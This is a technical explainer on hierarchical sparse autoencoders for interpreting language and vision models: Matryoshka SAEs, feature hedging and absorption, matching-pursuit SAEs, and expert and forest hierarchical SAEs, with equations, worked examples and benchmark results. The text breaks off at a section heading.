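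Three other tests measured how well single features or small sets of features match a concept. In sparse probing, a classifier identifies a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most relevant feature. On this test, Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level and were the best of all designs at low L0. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, such as using gender to guess a profession, and checks whether deleting a few features removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's classifier. Matryoshka SAEs scored well above every flat design on these last two tests.

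The Matryoshka features also shared fewer components. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors, it explained 42% of their variance for Matryoshka and 55% for BatchTopK. The two designs scored about the same when a language model rated how easy their features were to explain.

Performance on most of these tests improved or held steady as the Matryoshka dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while flat designs often got worse. But the Matryoshka SAE was no better than the others on a model trained to play chess, and somewhat worse at high L0. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

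In one Matryoshka SAE, most of the active features came from the early part of the dictionary. The SAE had 36,864 features with 32 active at a time, and on average 22 of those 32 (69%) were among the first 2,304 features (6% of the dictionary).

The number of prefixes is also a compromise. With three prefixes, the SAE lost less of Gemma's performance but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but made Gemma's predictions considerably worse, and its features were harder to explain. Bussmann and colleagues also tried to stop the errors of larger prefixes from changing the features in smaller ones, which reduced absorption at low L0 but made most other results worse.

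### Feature hedging

A short prefix also causes a problem because it has too few features to represent all the concepts in the data. In the two-concept example, the faithful parent feature gives the first prefix an average error of 0.1. Tilting this feature 22.5 degrees towards the child, to 0.92p + 0.38c, reduces the error to 0.059, the lowest possible with a single feature. The tilted feature wrongly adds some of c when the child is absent, but the reduction in error when the child is present outweighs this.

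Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and showed it in SAEs with a single feature. In one test, the parent concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 20% of those. The learned feature was the parent's direction plus about a quarter of the child's. (The calculation above gives 0.24 for these frequencies.) A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because including the child's direction never makes the feature fire on additional inputs.

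Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. When two concepts merely tended to occur together, the feature mixed them if the L1 penalty was weak and learned a clean direction if it was strong. When they tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the other concept, and no penalty prevented it. An SAE with two features recovered both concepts in each of these cases, so hedging came from having too few features.

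Hedging grows in narrower dictionaries, where the child has no feature of its own, whereas absorption grows in wider ones. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity pressure. It changes the parent's encoder row and decoder vector in the same direction, while absorption changes only the encoder row.

Chanin and colleagues used this difference to measure hedging in real models. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, then trained the original and the extended version on the same 250 million tokens. If an old feature had been hedging, its decoder vector should lose some of its component along the new features' directions after they are added. Their "hedging degree" is the average change in the old decoder vectors within the space that the new ones span, minus the change that 64 random vectors would capture.

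On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in larger ones, but it didn't disappear even at 65,536. In one case, a single feature added to an SAE came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. The old feature that lost most of the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links and for other purposes. The old feature seems to have been a broad one that had absorbed part of a specific one because the SAE had no separate feature for it.

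The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues argue that the method reduces absorption but increases hedging. The larger prefixes limit the hedging. In the two-concept example, adding the full dictionary's error to the first prefix's error reduces the tilt with the lowest loss from 22.5 to about 13 degrees. The faithful solution, which has no tilt, still doesn't minimize the loss.

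### Reweighting the prefixes

Chanin and colleagues propose giving each prefix a weight βₘ:

L(x) = Σₘ βₘ(‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ) + α·L_aux

Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on the first m features, which is zero for TopK-type SAEs. This is the standard Matryoshka loss if every weight is 1, and the loss of a flat SAE if only the full dictionary has a weight above 0. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row and absorption subtracts some, so the aim is to find weights in between at which the two errors cancel.

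In the two-concept example, reducing the first prefix's weight from 1 to 0.25 reduces the best tilt from 13 to 6 degrees. Full absorption then adds 0.025 to the loss instead of 0.1, so a smaller weight protects less against absorption.

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one parent and three equally common children. A weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave an almost perfect SAE, but they started training from the correct solution, so the test shows only that training stays near it. When the children instead appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all three. At the best weight, 0.17, the parent feature still hedged towards the most common child and lost some activation to the rarest.

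On Gemma 2 2B, they used five prefixes of 128 to 32,768 features and multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each step down in prefix size. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both the flat and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. The absorption rate stayed low. But spurious correlation removal improved with larger factors, even though it is supposed to measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. The researchers couldn't fully explain the disagreement.

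Bussmann and colleagues had already tried and rejected unequal weights. Weighting each prefix by the number of features it added improved the model's predictions but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal. The two findings are compatible because that rule is much steeper. With their five standard groups, it would give the smallest prefix only a seventeenth of the largest one's weight. Mildly reducing the weight on smaller prefixes seems to help on several tests, but a steep reduction brings back the behaviour of a flat SAE.

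### Nested sparsity and unequal penalties

The name "Matryoshka" also covers a design that nests something different. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space. Their SAE can use the whole dictionary at every level, but each level keeps a different number of active features:

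L(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

Here x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ strongest features, and k doubles from one level to the next. The weights αᵢ are either all equal or larger for the sparser levels. After training, a user can keep any number of features or drop the limit.

With larger weights on the sparser levels, the SAE fell between a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE in both sparsity and reconstruction. On ImageNet images, 83% of its activations were zero and it left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 65% and 0.4% for the ReLU SAE and 90% and 1.1% for the TopK SAE. About a sixth of its dictionary was active on each image, which is dense by the standards of language models.

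This loss doesn't discourage absorption the way nested dictionaries do, although Zaigrajew and colleagues expect its sparser levels to capture broad concepts. In the two-concept example, suppose the first level keeps one feature and the second keeps two. On the input p + c, the faithful SAE must drop one of its two features at the first level, which gives an average error of 0.1. The absorbed SAE uses only one feature on every input, so it has no error at either level. Nested sparsity therefore favours the absorbed solution here, even without a separate sparsity penalty.

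In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren change the penalty instead. Their exponentially weighted group SAE (EWG-SAE) splits the dictionary into five groups and halves the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption and good reconstruction.

The two-concept example suggests why this could work. With decoder vectors of length one, where the absorbed child fires at √2 instead of 1, absorption removes 0.1 units of parent activation and adds 0.041 units of child activation. Absorption no longer lowers the total penalty once the child's penalty per unit of activation is more than 2.4 times the parent's, which requires the parent to be at least two groups later than the child. Putting frequent features in a low-penalty group also reduces the total penalty the most. But nothing forces a parent and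 child into groups that far apart, and if they share a group, the penalty favors absorption as much as in a flat SAE.

### Adoption and stability

The nested-dictionary version has become a common choice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page lists Matryoshka training as one of the collection's improvements. Researchers also use nested dictionaries outside language models. *CFM* (2026), a study of a vision model, divides a dictionary of 8,192 concepts into six groups, the smallest with about 65.

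Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that Matryoshka features can still be redundant and that the same useful features don't reliably return in another training run. To find a more stable set, they score the features in the smallest prefix by their effect on the language model's next-token loss. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze the encoder rows of those features, and train everything else again from scratch. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, the last two selections had 197 features in common. New SAEs built around these features improved on several benchmark scores. The method selects features for their effect on the model's predictions, so they needn't be the broadest ones.

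### Matching pursuit

A Matryoshka SAE still computes all of its feature scores at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, computes them again after each choice. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, turn it into an SAE encoder, which they call MP-SAE. It has no separate encoder matrix and uses the decoder vectors, all of length one, to detect features as well as to reconstruct. For an activation x:

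1. Subtract the constant offset from x. The result is the first residual r, the part of the input that still needs explaining.
2. Take the dot product of r with every decoder vector, and choose the feature with the largest one. Call its decoder vector d and the dot product z.
3. Add z to the feature's activation and zd to the reconstruction, and subtract zd from r.
4. Return to step 2 with the new residual, until the chosen number of steps is complete.

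After each step, the residual has no component along the chosen vector, since d·(r − zd) = z − z = 0. Its squared length falls by z², so further steps never make the reconstruction worse. The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the most recently chosen vector, and a later step can reintroduce a small component along an earlier one. Each step compares the residual with the dictionary again, so choosing 40 features takes 40 rounds, while a TopK SAE needs one.

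Matching pursuit has an advantage when features overlap. Suppose the decoder vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a cosine of 0.6, and the input is exactly the "Monday" vector. Taking dot products once gives "Monday" a score of 1 and "Tuesday" a score of 0.6, even though the input contains no "Tuesday" feature. Matching pursuit picks "Monday" and subtracts it, leaving a residual of zero, so "Tuesday" now scores 0. A flat SAE can avoid the false score only by learning an encoder row that differs from the decoder vector or by keeping the decoder vectors nearly orthogonal.

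*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) connects this to hierarchies through "conditional orthogonality". Assign every concept to a level ℓ in the hierarchy. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Vectors at the same level may overlap, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" can be similar, but both must be orthogonal to "time". The paper presents this condition as a restatement of Park and colleagues' geometry, but it is stronger than the result described earlier, in which a parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself. Conditional orthogonality applies to all concepts on different levels, including those on unrelated branches.

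Choosing features one at a time doesn't by itself prevent absorption. In the two-concept example, a dictionary could contain p and the absorbed child vector (p + c)/√2. The absorbed vector has the larger dot product with the input p + c (1.41 against 1), so it is chosen first and leaves no residual. The input p also takes one step, using the parent. The faithful dictionary needs two steps for p + c, so a tight limit on the number of steps also favours absorption.

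The faithful dictionary does better when the strengths of the two concepts vary independently, because it can represent any mixture of p and c exactly. For an input such as p + 1.5c, the absorbed dictionary leaves an error that further steps can't remove, because its only vector containing c combines it with p in a fixed ratio.

### The 20-node tree

In its main test of MP-SAE on hierarchical data, *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses a variant of Bussmann and colleagues' artificial tree. The tree has 20 concepts, each with its own direction in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of these have three children each. Every input contains exactly one parent. Each parent with children occurs in 20% of inputs, and each of the other eight in 5%. When a parent with children is present, each of its children has a 20% chance of appearing, and no two appear together. Inputs therefore contain 1.36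 concepts on average. Each concept's strength varies around 1.5.

The researchers also gave concepts within a level correlations ranging from 0 to 0.9. They scored each SAE on whether it reproduced these correlations and kept concepts on different levels orthogonal.

| SAE | Between parent and child | Within a level |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and BatchTopK | Absorption, with child vectors that contain the parent's | Partly reproduced the true similarity |
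| Matryoshka | Avoided absorption in some runs | Lost the similarity, and made siblings negatively correlated |
| MP-SAE | Recovered the structure at correlations of 0 and 0.3 | Exact at 0 and 0.3, partial at 0.6, lost at 0.9 |

The Matryoshka result is weaker than Bussmann and colleagues' original result. With no correlation between siblings, two of the four runs shown in detail failed. Hedging could explain the negative correlations in the successful runs. If the parent's decoder vector contains a little of every child, the feature for one child has to subtract its siblings' contributions, so each child's vector contains a negative amount of the others.

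At a correlation of 0.9, MP-SAE still separated parents from children but used only one child feature per parent, because the three siblings were so similar that one vector could represent them all.

The conditions suited MP-SAE in two ways. The varying strengths penalise absorbed vectors, as in the example above. The other SAEs were also trained towards an L0 of 1.36, while MP-SAE could keep selecting features until the residual was very small or its choice of features stopped changing, so its training didn't reward using fewer features. The true dictionary had only 20 concepts, and MP-SAE did badly in later tests on parent-child pairs and on much larger artificial datasets.

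### From coarse to fine on real data

Costa and colleagues also trained MP-SAE on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 features and ten steps. The features with the largest average activations looked like whole digits, and MP-SAE tended to pick them in the first steps. Later steps added pen strokes. The flat SAEs showed little difference between their strongest and most frequent features.

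This order runs from coarse to fine, which is different from broad to specific. A whole "3" accounts for more of an image than a short stroke does, but it applies to fewer images. The whole-digit features also tended to fire somewhat less often. A parent feature should fire on more inputs than its children, so the early features here are not parents of the later ones by this measure.

On image models such as CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more variance than flat SAEs with the same number of active features. Its dictionaries contained more overlapping vectors, but the vectors selected for the same input overlapped less. Users could change the number of steps after training, and the error kept falling with each additional feature, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when it uses more features than it did in training. Small experiments on a language model trained on children's stories showed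 the same pattern.

These results show that the encoder is efficient and are consistent with features that a single round of dot products would miss, but they don't show that the features form a hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a way to test assumptions about how models represent concepts rather than as a generally superior SAE. It warns that the method may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy, and that a greedy choice at one step can lead to a worse result overall.

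### An order without parents

Neither method records which feature is the parent of which. In the Gemma 2 2B SAE, a feature in the second group follows 2,048 earlier ones, but the Matryoshka loss doesn't assign it to any of them because the loss depends only on their combined reconstruction. A "Monday" feature can fire when the "time" feature is inactive, and its true parent may even be in its own group. The order in which MP-SAE picks features doesn't identify parents either. If a token involves both time and politics, the algorithm may pick "time", then "politics", then "Monday", so the feature before "Monday" is not its parent.

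Researchers who want a tree therefore have to build it after training. For the children's stories model, Bussmann and colleagues compared features in SAEs of increasing size. They computed the masked cosine similarity on tokens where the candidate child fired, multiplied it by the ratio of the child's highest activation to the parent's, and accepted pairs that scored above 0.6. Some features had several parents under this rule, but the published trees show only the best match. The links depend entirely on which features fire together and how strongly, and the same kind of evidence made "Republican" look like a child of "time".

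## Attaching a small dictionary to each broad feature

A Matryoshka SAE can learn both "dog" and "corgi", but it doesn't record that the two are related. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this link into the model. Its hierarchical SAE gives each broad feature a small dictionary of child features, which runs only when the broad feature fires. The paper calls a broad feature and its dictionary an "expert", a term from mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their parts on each input. Earlier SAEs used this kind of routing to save computation, but didn't separate broad features from specific ones.

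The expert H-SAE follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a difference that sets corgis apart from other dogs. Muchane and colleagues assume that the differences for all breeds lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so a few numbers can tell one breed from another.

### From "dog" to "corgi"

Suppose a sentence about a royal corgi produces the activation

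x = 0.8·u_dog + 0.5·u_corgi + 0.4·u_royal

where the three vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and u_corgi is the difference between a corgi and dogs in general. One of the paper's H-SAEs has about 16,000 experts with 16 children each, and its subspaces have four dimensions. If it has learned suitable features, it handles x as follows:

1. The top-level encoder scores every broad feature, and the model keeps the 32 highest scores. "Dog" scores 0.8 and "royalty" scores 0.4.
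2. Each of the 32 broad features contributes its decoder vector times its score. The contribution of "dog" is 0.8·u_dog.
3. The "dog" expert multiplies x by a matrix of its own, which reduces the activation from 2,304 numbers to four. Ideally, these four numbers keep the differences between breeds and drop everything else, including the royal theme.
4. A small encoder scores the 16 children using only the four numbers. If "corgi" scores 0.5 and "greyhound" 0.1, the expert keeps "corgi" and drops the rest.
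5. A small decoder turns the score into a point in the four-dimensional subspace, and another matrix maps this point back to full length, as 0.5·u_corgi.
6. The other 31 active experts do the same with their own children, and the model adds up all the contributions.

As an equation, this is

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Vⱼx))

The sum runs over the 32 active experts. zⱼ is the broad feature's activation, dⱼ its decoder vector, Vⱼ the matrix that maps into the subspace, Uⱼ the matrix that maps back, and SAEⱼ the small SAE in between. Vⱼ and Uⱼ are separate learned matrices, and neither has to be a projection in the strict mathematical sense.

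The "corgi" feature can't fire unless "dog" is among the 32 active broad features, so activation coverage is always 1. Sixteen vectors in four dimensions must overlap a good deal, but this does little harm to the reconstruction because an expert never adds two of its children together.

### The training loss

The loss has four terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1·‖x − x̂_high‖² + 0.1·L_ortho + 0.001·L_sparse

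The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second measures the error of x̂_high, the reconstruction from the broad features alone. Without this term, a broad feature could act only as a switch for its children and contribute nothing meaningful of its own. Muchane and colleagues give it a low weight because the broad features alone have less capacity than the whole model. It works much like the loss on the inner prefix of a Matryoshka SAE, with a weight of 0.1.

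L_ortho penalises any overlap between each broad feature's encoder row and the decoder vectors of all the other broad features. Two separate "dog" features, for example, would overlap strongly. L_sparse is an L1 penalty on the activations at both levels.

Muchane and colleagues don't consider L_ortho or L_sparse essential. They trained small H-SAEs with and without each term, looked at the features for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago", and saw no obvious difference in quality. They kept L_ortho because it reduces the number of dead features, so they could leave out the extra loss that Gao and colleagues use for this. They kept L_sparse, the L1 penalty, to discourage very weak activations, which often had no clear meaning. These tests didn't cover the top-level reconstruction term.

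That term discourages absorption by penalising a parent that fires below full strength. Suppose "dog" fires at strength a instead of 1 on corgis, and the "corgi" child supplies the missing part of the dog direction. The full reconstruction is just as good, but the top-level error on those inputs grows by (1 − a)², which adds 0.1·(1 − a)² to the loss.

Absorption can still occur between two broad features, because the top level is an ordinary TopK SAE. The top-level reconstruction term encourages this, because a broad "corgi" feature that includes the dog direction reconstructs corgis better than "dog" does alone. The main protection is the top level's small size, which leaves little room for individual breeds, and the "dog" expert can represent them more efficiently.

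### Why the children add little computation

A flat TopK SAE uses almost all of its computation to score features, because it compares the activation with every encoder row. The H-SAE does this only for broad features. The table shows the number of multiplications for one activation with 2,304 entries (the size in Gemma 2 2B), when the H-SAE has 16,384 experts, 16 children per expert, four-dimensional subspaces and 32 active experts.

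| Step | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Score all broad features | 16,384 × 2,304 | 37,748,736 |
| Map into 32 subspaces | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |
| Score the children | 32 × 16 × 4 | 2,048 |
| Decode the children | at most 32 × 16 × 4 | 2,048 |
| Map back to full length | 32 × 4 × 2,304 | 294,912 |
| Add the broad features' decoder vectors | 32 × 2,304 | 73,728 |

The hierarchy adds about 594,000 multiplications to the 37.8 million that a flat SAE with 16,384 features needs, an increase of 1.6%. It expands the dictionary to 278,528 features. A flat SAE of that size would need about 17 times as much computation as the H-SAE.

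The saving doesn't extend to storage. A flat feature has an encoder row and a decoder vector, which total 4,608 parameters. Each expert adds 18,560, nearly all in the two matrices that map into and out of its subspace. The H-SAE therefore has about five times as many parameters as a flat SAE with the same number of broad features.

Training also takes little compute, because each input updates only the experts it activates. Muchane and colleagues note that the hierarchy requires exactly as much computation as the dead-feature loss they used for their flat SAEs. With simple implementations of both, the H-SAE trained slightly faster.

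### Reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues trained on 1 billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, about half from English Wikipedia and the rest from Wikipedias in other languages. Their H-SAEs had either 16 children per expert and four-dimensional subspaces, or 64 children and eight-dimensional ones. The baselines, flat TopK SAEs trained on the same data, reconstructed activations about as well as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. Both designs used k = 32.

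At each dictionary size, the H-SAEs explained more variance than the flat SAEs and degraded Gemma's predictions less. Muchane and colleagues call the improvement dramatic but say they expected it, because the child features add capacity.

They report that an H-SAE with 64 children per expert matches a flat SAE while using a quarter of the compute. They give the flat SAE's size as "32 top-level features", which is almost certainly a slip for 32,000, since 32 is the number of features active at a time. If so, the compute calculation suggests that the H-SAE has about 8,000 experts. With 8,192 experts, it would need 20.2 million multiplications per activation, or 27% of the 75.6 million for a flat SAE with 32,768 features.

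On this reading, the H-SAE would have 16 times as many features and 2.3 times as many parameters as the flat SAE. It can also use up to 64 features on each input, compared with 32 for the flat SAE, because each of its 32 active experts can add a child feature. The result is good evidence that the H-SAE saves computation, but weak evidence that a hierarchy represents activations better than a flat dictionary with the same number of active features.

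A later experiment on images came closer to an equal comparison. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained an H-SAE with 361 experts and 16 children each, for a total of 6,137 features, and a flat TopK SAE with 6,144. Both used 64 active features. The H-SAE left more variance unexplained on the encodings of all three image models they tested:

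| Image encodings from | Flat TopK | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| DINOv2 | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 19.2% | 21.7% |

On CLIP and DINOv2, the two SAEs also had nearly the same number of parameters, and the H-SAE needed less than a quarter of the computation, counted in the same way as above. But its reconstruction was no longer better. The results might differ on text, or with thousands of broad features instead of 361.

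### Absorption and translated sentences

Better reconstruction would be of little use if the features became harder to interpret. Muchane and colleagues consider general automated interpretability scores misleading for abstract features, so they tested for absorption and redundancy.

On SAEBench's first-letter task, the H-SAEs showed less absorption than the flat SAEs. Their absorption still increased with dictionary size, but more slowly. This is consistent with the experts taking over some of the specific features while the top level remains an ordinary SAE.

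The redundancy test checks for features that duplicate each other across languages, such as separate features for an English and a French full stop. Muchane and colleagues took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens and had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, translate them into French, Spanish and German. They recorded the eight most active features on the last token of each version. For each pair of versions compared, they counted the features that appeared in only one of the two lists. The count runs from 0, if all eight features are the same, to 16, if none are.

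| Languages | Flat SAE | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 9.8 | 8.4 |
| English and Spanish | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| English and German | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| French and Spanish | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| French and German | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Spanish and German | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The H-SAE did better on every pair, though the gain was modest. For English and French, the lists shared an average of 3.8 features instead of 3.1. Even an ideal dictionary wouldn't always reach eight, because translation can change which word comes last. The test doesn't show whether the hierarchy caused the gain, since a flat SAE with fewer, broader features might also share more of them across languages.

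### The hierarchy in examples

Neither test measures whether a child belongs under its parent. For this, Muchane and colleagues rely on examples, including a public notebook with hundreds of features. One expert fires on words about marriage, and its children include "divorce" and "engagement". Another fires on question words, with children for "what", "where" and "who". An "airport" expert has one child for American airports, one for the size of airports and one for the word "airport". A "Bay Area" expert has a child for Stanford.

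Only some of these are hierarchies in the sense that a corgi is a dog. "Who" is a question word, but Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, and a divorce is the end of a marriage. The children often seem to be things that come up within the parent's topic, which may still help someone browsing the dictionary.

The examples are also selective. An expert keeps its highest-scoring child even if the score is close to zero, so many of the children it keeps contribute almost nothing. This was clear in an H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on Gemma's unembedding vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. On "Queen", a "king" feature fired at 0.53, while its child for words such as "crown" stayed below 0.001. On "Chicago", a feature for US states had a clearly active child for Midwestern states. The pattern was similar on activations from inside Gemma, but the published examples of those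 include only cases with a strongly active child.

Another weakness is that the main H-SAEs measure error by Euclidean distance on unwhitened activations. In the unembedding experiment, the features were meaningful only after whitening, the rescaling that Park and colleagues also needed. Muchane and colleagues suggest that a different measure of error could greatly improve the features.

On image encodings, Grandien and colleagues later found that the H-SAE's hierarchy carried little meaning.

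### Two levels and one child at a time

An H-SAE has exactly two levels, so it can't represent a chain such as "animal", "dog" and "corgi". If "animal" and "dog" are both broad features, the architecture doesn't link them.

Every expert has the same number of children, regardless of how many natural subdivisions its concept has. With 64 children each, a "question word" expert has more than it needs and a "city" expert has far too few, but the spare children can't move from one to the other. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, children that have stopped firing can move to another parent during training.

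Keeping one child per expert makes sense for alternatives such as breeds, since a dog is rarely both a corgi and a greyhound. It works less well when a concept varies in several ways. "Corgi puppy" specifies both a breed and an age, but the "dog" expert can represent only one of them. Representing both requires either a separate broad feature for the other or a single child for the combination, which is another case of composition.

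In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) relax this last restriction in a variant for image classifiers by letting a parent have several active children. The small encoders also read the full input instead of a projection into a subspace. In principle, each child could have its own dictionary, and so on to any depth, but Hill et al. tested only two levels.

For the artificial images of kitchens, they also had labels to check the result against. The broad features should be ingredients, and their children should be variants such as "red apple". Most of the variants had a matching child feature in every training run. A classifier trained on the discovered concepts recognised the matched ingredients with an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 and the matched variants with 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages exclude every concept whose best match scored 0.7 or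 less, so they describe only the part of the hierarchy that the SAE found.

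## Linking dictionaries of increasing size into a forest

The expert H-SAE stops at two levels and gives every parent the same number of children. Feature splitting suggests a less rigid way to build a hierarchy. If a small SAE has a "time" feature and a larger one has "day" and "week" features, the two dictionaries already contain a parent and its children, and only the links are missing. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs of increasing size together and learn the links during training. Each feature has at most one parent, in the next coarser SAE, and some have none. The result is a forest, meaning a set of separate trees. (They call the design HSAE. The name "forest HSAE" distinguishes it from the expert H-SAE.)

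### Splitting as evidence of structure

Most research on SAEs treats splitting as a defect, but Luo and colleagues see it as evidence that language models organise concepts hierarchically. Chanin and colleagues argue that such splits aren't robust, because of absorption.

Some splits are also more informative than others. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers a split desirable if it introduces a new conceptual distinction and wasteful if it produces, for example, dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

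Similar features in dictionaries of different sizes don't always come from splitting. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs of three sizes trained on astronomy papers. One group of features multiplied at each larger size, as expected from splitting. Another feature appeared exactly once at every size, with cosine similarities above 0.98. In a third case, the nearest features in the larger SAEs had no meaningful relation to a split. A method that links similar features across sizes can therefore link a concept to a special case, a copy of itself or something irrelevant.

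Larger dictionaries may often contain copies of features from smaller ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with at least one decoder vector in each larger SAE.

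Peng and colleagues also found that some splits reverse. In the smallest SAE for one of the models, a feature for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of the test cases starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". In the SAE with 2,048 features, these figures fell to 24% and 39%, and "ab" and "as" had their own features. The general "a" feature recovered in the largest SAEs. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from too tight a limit on active features.

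A training setting can create or remove splits, which weakens the case for treating them as a direct view of the model's concepts. But the children in this example are real special cases of the parent, so a split can still show which features to link.

### Matching a parent's output to its children's

The four SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each has its own sparsity penalty, which Luo and colleagues adjust throughout training to keep L0 near a target, usually 50.

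Each SAE also has to reconstruct the whole activation by itself, so a child feature is a more detailed version of its parent. A "corgi" feature has to include the dog direction, whereas its counterpart in an expert H-SAE adds only the difference between "dog" and "corgi".

The parent-children loss asks the two versions to agree. For each parent, it compares what the parent adds to its SAE's reconstruction with what its children together add to theirs:

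L_pc = Σ ‖f_parent·d_parent − Σ f_child·d_child‖²

The outer sum runs over parents and the inner sum over each parent's children. Here f is a feature's activation and d is its decoder vector. The total loss includes this term, weighted by ρ, and the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties of the four SAEs.

Suppose the activation for "Monday" is p + 0.5r, where p is a general time direction and r is an orthogonal refinement, both of length one. The table gives the penalty for one "time" parent before multiplying by ρ. In the last row, s is another orthogonal refinement for "morning".

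| Parent's output | Children's combined output | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| p | p + 0.5r, from "Monday" | 0.25 |
| p | Nothing, because no child fires | 1 |
| Nothing | p + 0.5r, from "Monday" | 1.25 |
| p | p, from a copy of the parent | 0 |
| p | 2p + 0.5r + 0.5s, from "Monday" and "morning" | 1.5 |

The loss strongly discourages a parent and its children from firing separately, and it also discourages two children from firing together if both contain the full time direction. However, the loss is lowest when a child copies the parent and adds nothing specific.

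The finer SAE's reconstruction error penalizes copying, because dropping 0.5r from the output adds 0.25 to that error. If the parent's output stays at p, the best compromise keeps a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of the refinement, which is 91% when ρ is 0.1 and 50% when ρ is 1. Luo and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where a larger ρ brought parents and children into closer agreement but eventually lowered the variance explained.

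### Swapping parents for children

The other mechanism occasionally replaces a parent's output with its children's while the coarser SAE is reconstructing an activation:

x̂ = Σ [(1 − m)·f_parent·d_parent + m·Σ f_child·d_child]

For each parent, m is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. When "time" is swapped out and "Monday" fires, the coarser SAE still receives p + 0.5r. If no child fires, it loses p, and its squared error on that input rises by 1. The children therefore learn to substitute for their parent.

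The formula printed in the paper has its two cases reversed. Taken literally, it would keep the parent's output 5% of the time and swap it the other 95%. According to an appendix, setting both ρ and r to zero would turn the method into independent SAEs, which is true only if r is the probability of a swap, so the intended swap rate is 5%. With 50 active features, that rate swaps at most two or three parents per input on average, whereas the printed version would rebuild nearly the whole coarse reconstruction from the finer SAE's features.

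### Training the features and the links in turn

The losses need to know which features are linked, but the best links depend on what the features have learned. Luo and colleagues therefore alternate between the two:

1. Keep the links fixed and train all four SAEs by gradient descent for 5,000 steps, using the parent-children loss and the random swaps.
2. Keep the features fixed and compare each feature's encoder row with every encoder row in the next coarser SAE. Link the feature to the most similar one, but leave the 20% of features with the weakest matches without a parent.
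3. Return to the first step with the new links.

One pass over their 100 million activations, in batches of 1,024, takes about 98,000 steps, which allows 19 reassignments.

Similarity is a poor way to identify parents within a single dictionary, because a faithful parent and child have nearly orthogonal decoder vectors. It works better between SAEs that each reconstruct the whole activation. In the "Monday" example, the parent's output p and the child's output p + 0.5r have a cosine of 0.89. A copy of the parent, "time", would have a cosine of 1, so the rule links copies even more readily than special cases. Luo and colleagues also tried linking features by decoder vectors and by how often they fired together, and the final agreement between parents and children was nearly the same.

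Each SAE is twice the size of the next coarser one, and 80% of its features have a parent, so a parent has 1.6 children on average. The number can vary freely between parents.

The published examples look sensible. A "time" feature branches into one feature for days and another for longer periods. The "days" feature has children for words such as "today", for the word "day" and for parts of the day such as "morning". Another tree starts from writing and language, and its "written material" feature divides into documents and paper. Luo and colleagues caution that these labels simplify what the features fire on.

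### Tests against separately trained SAEs

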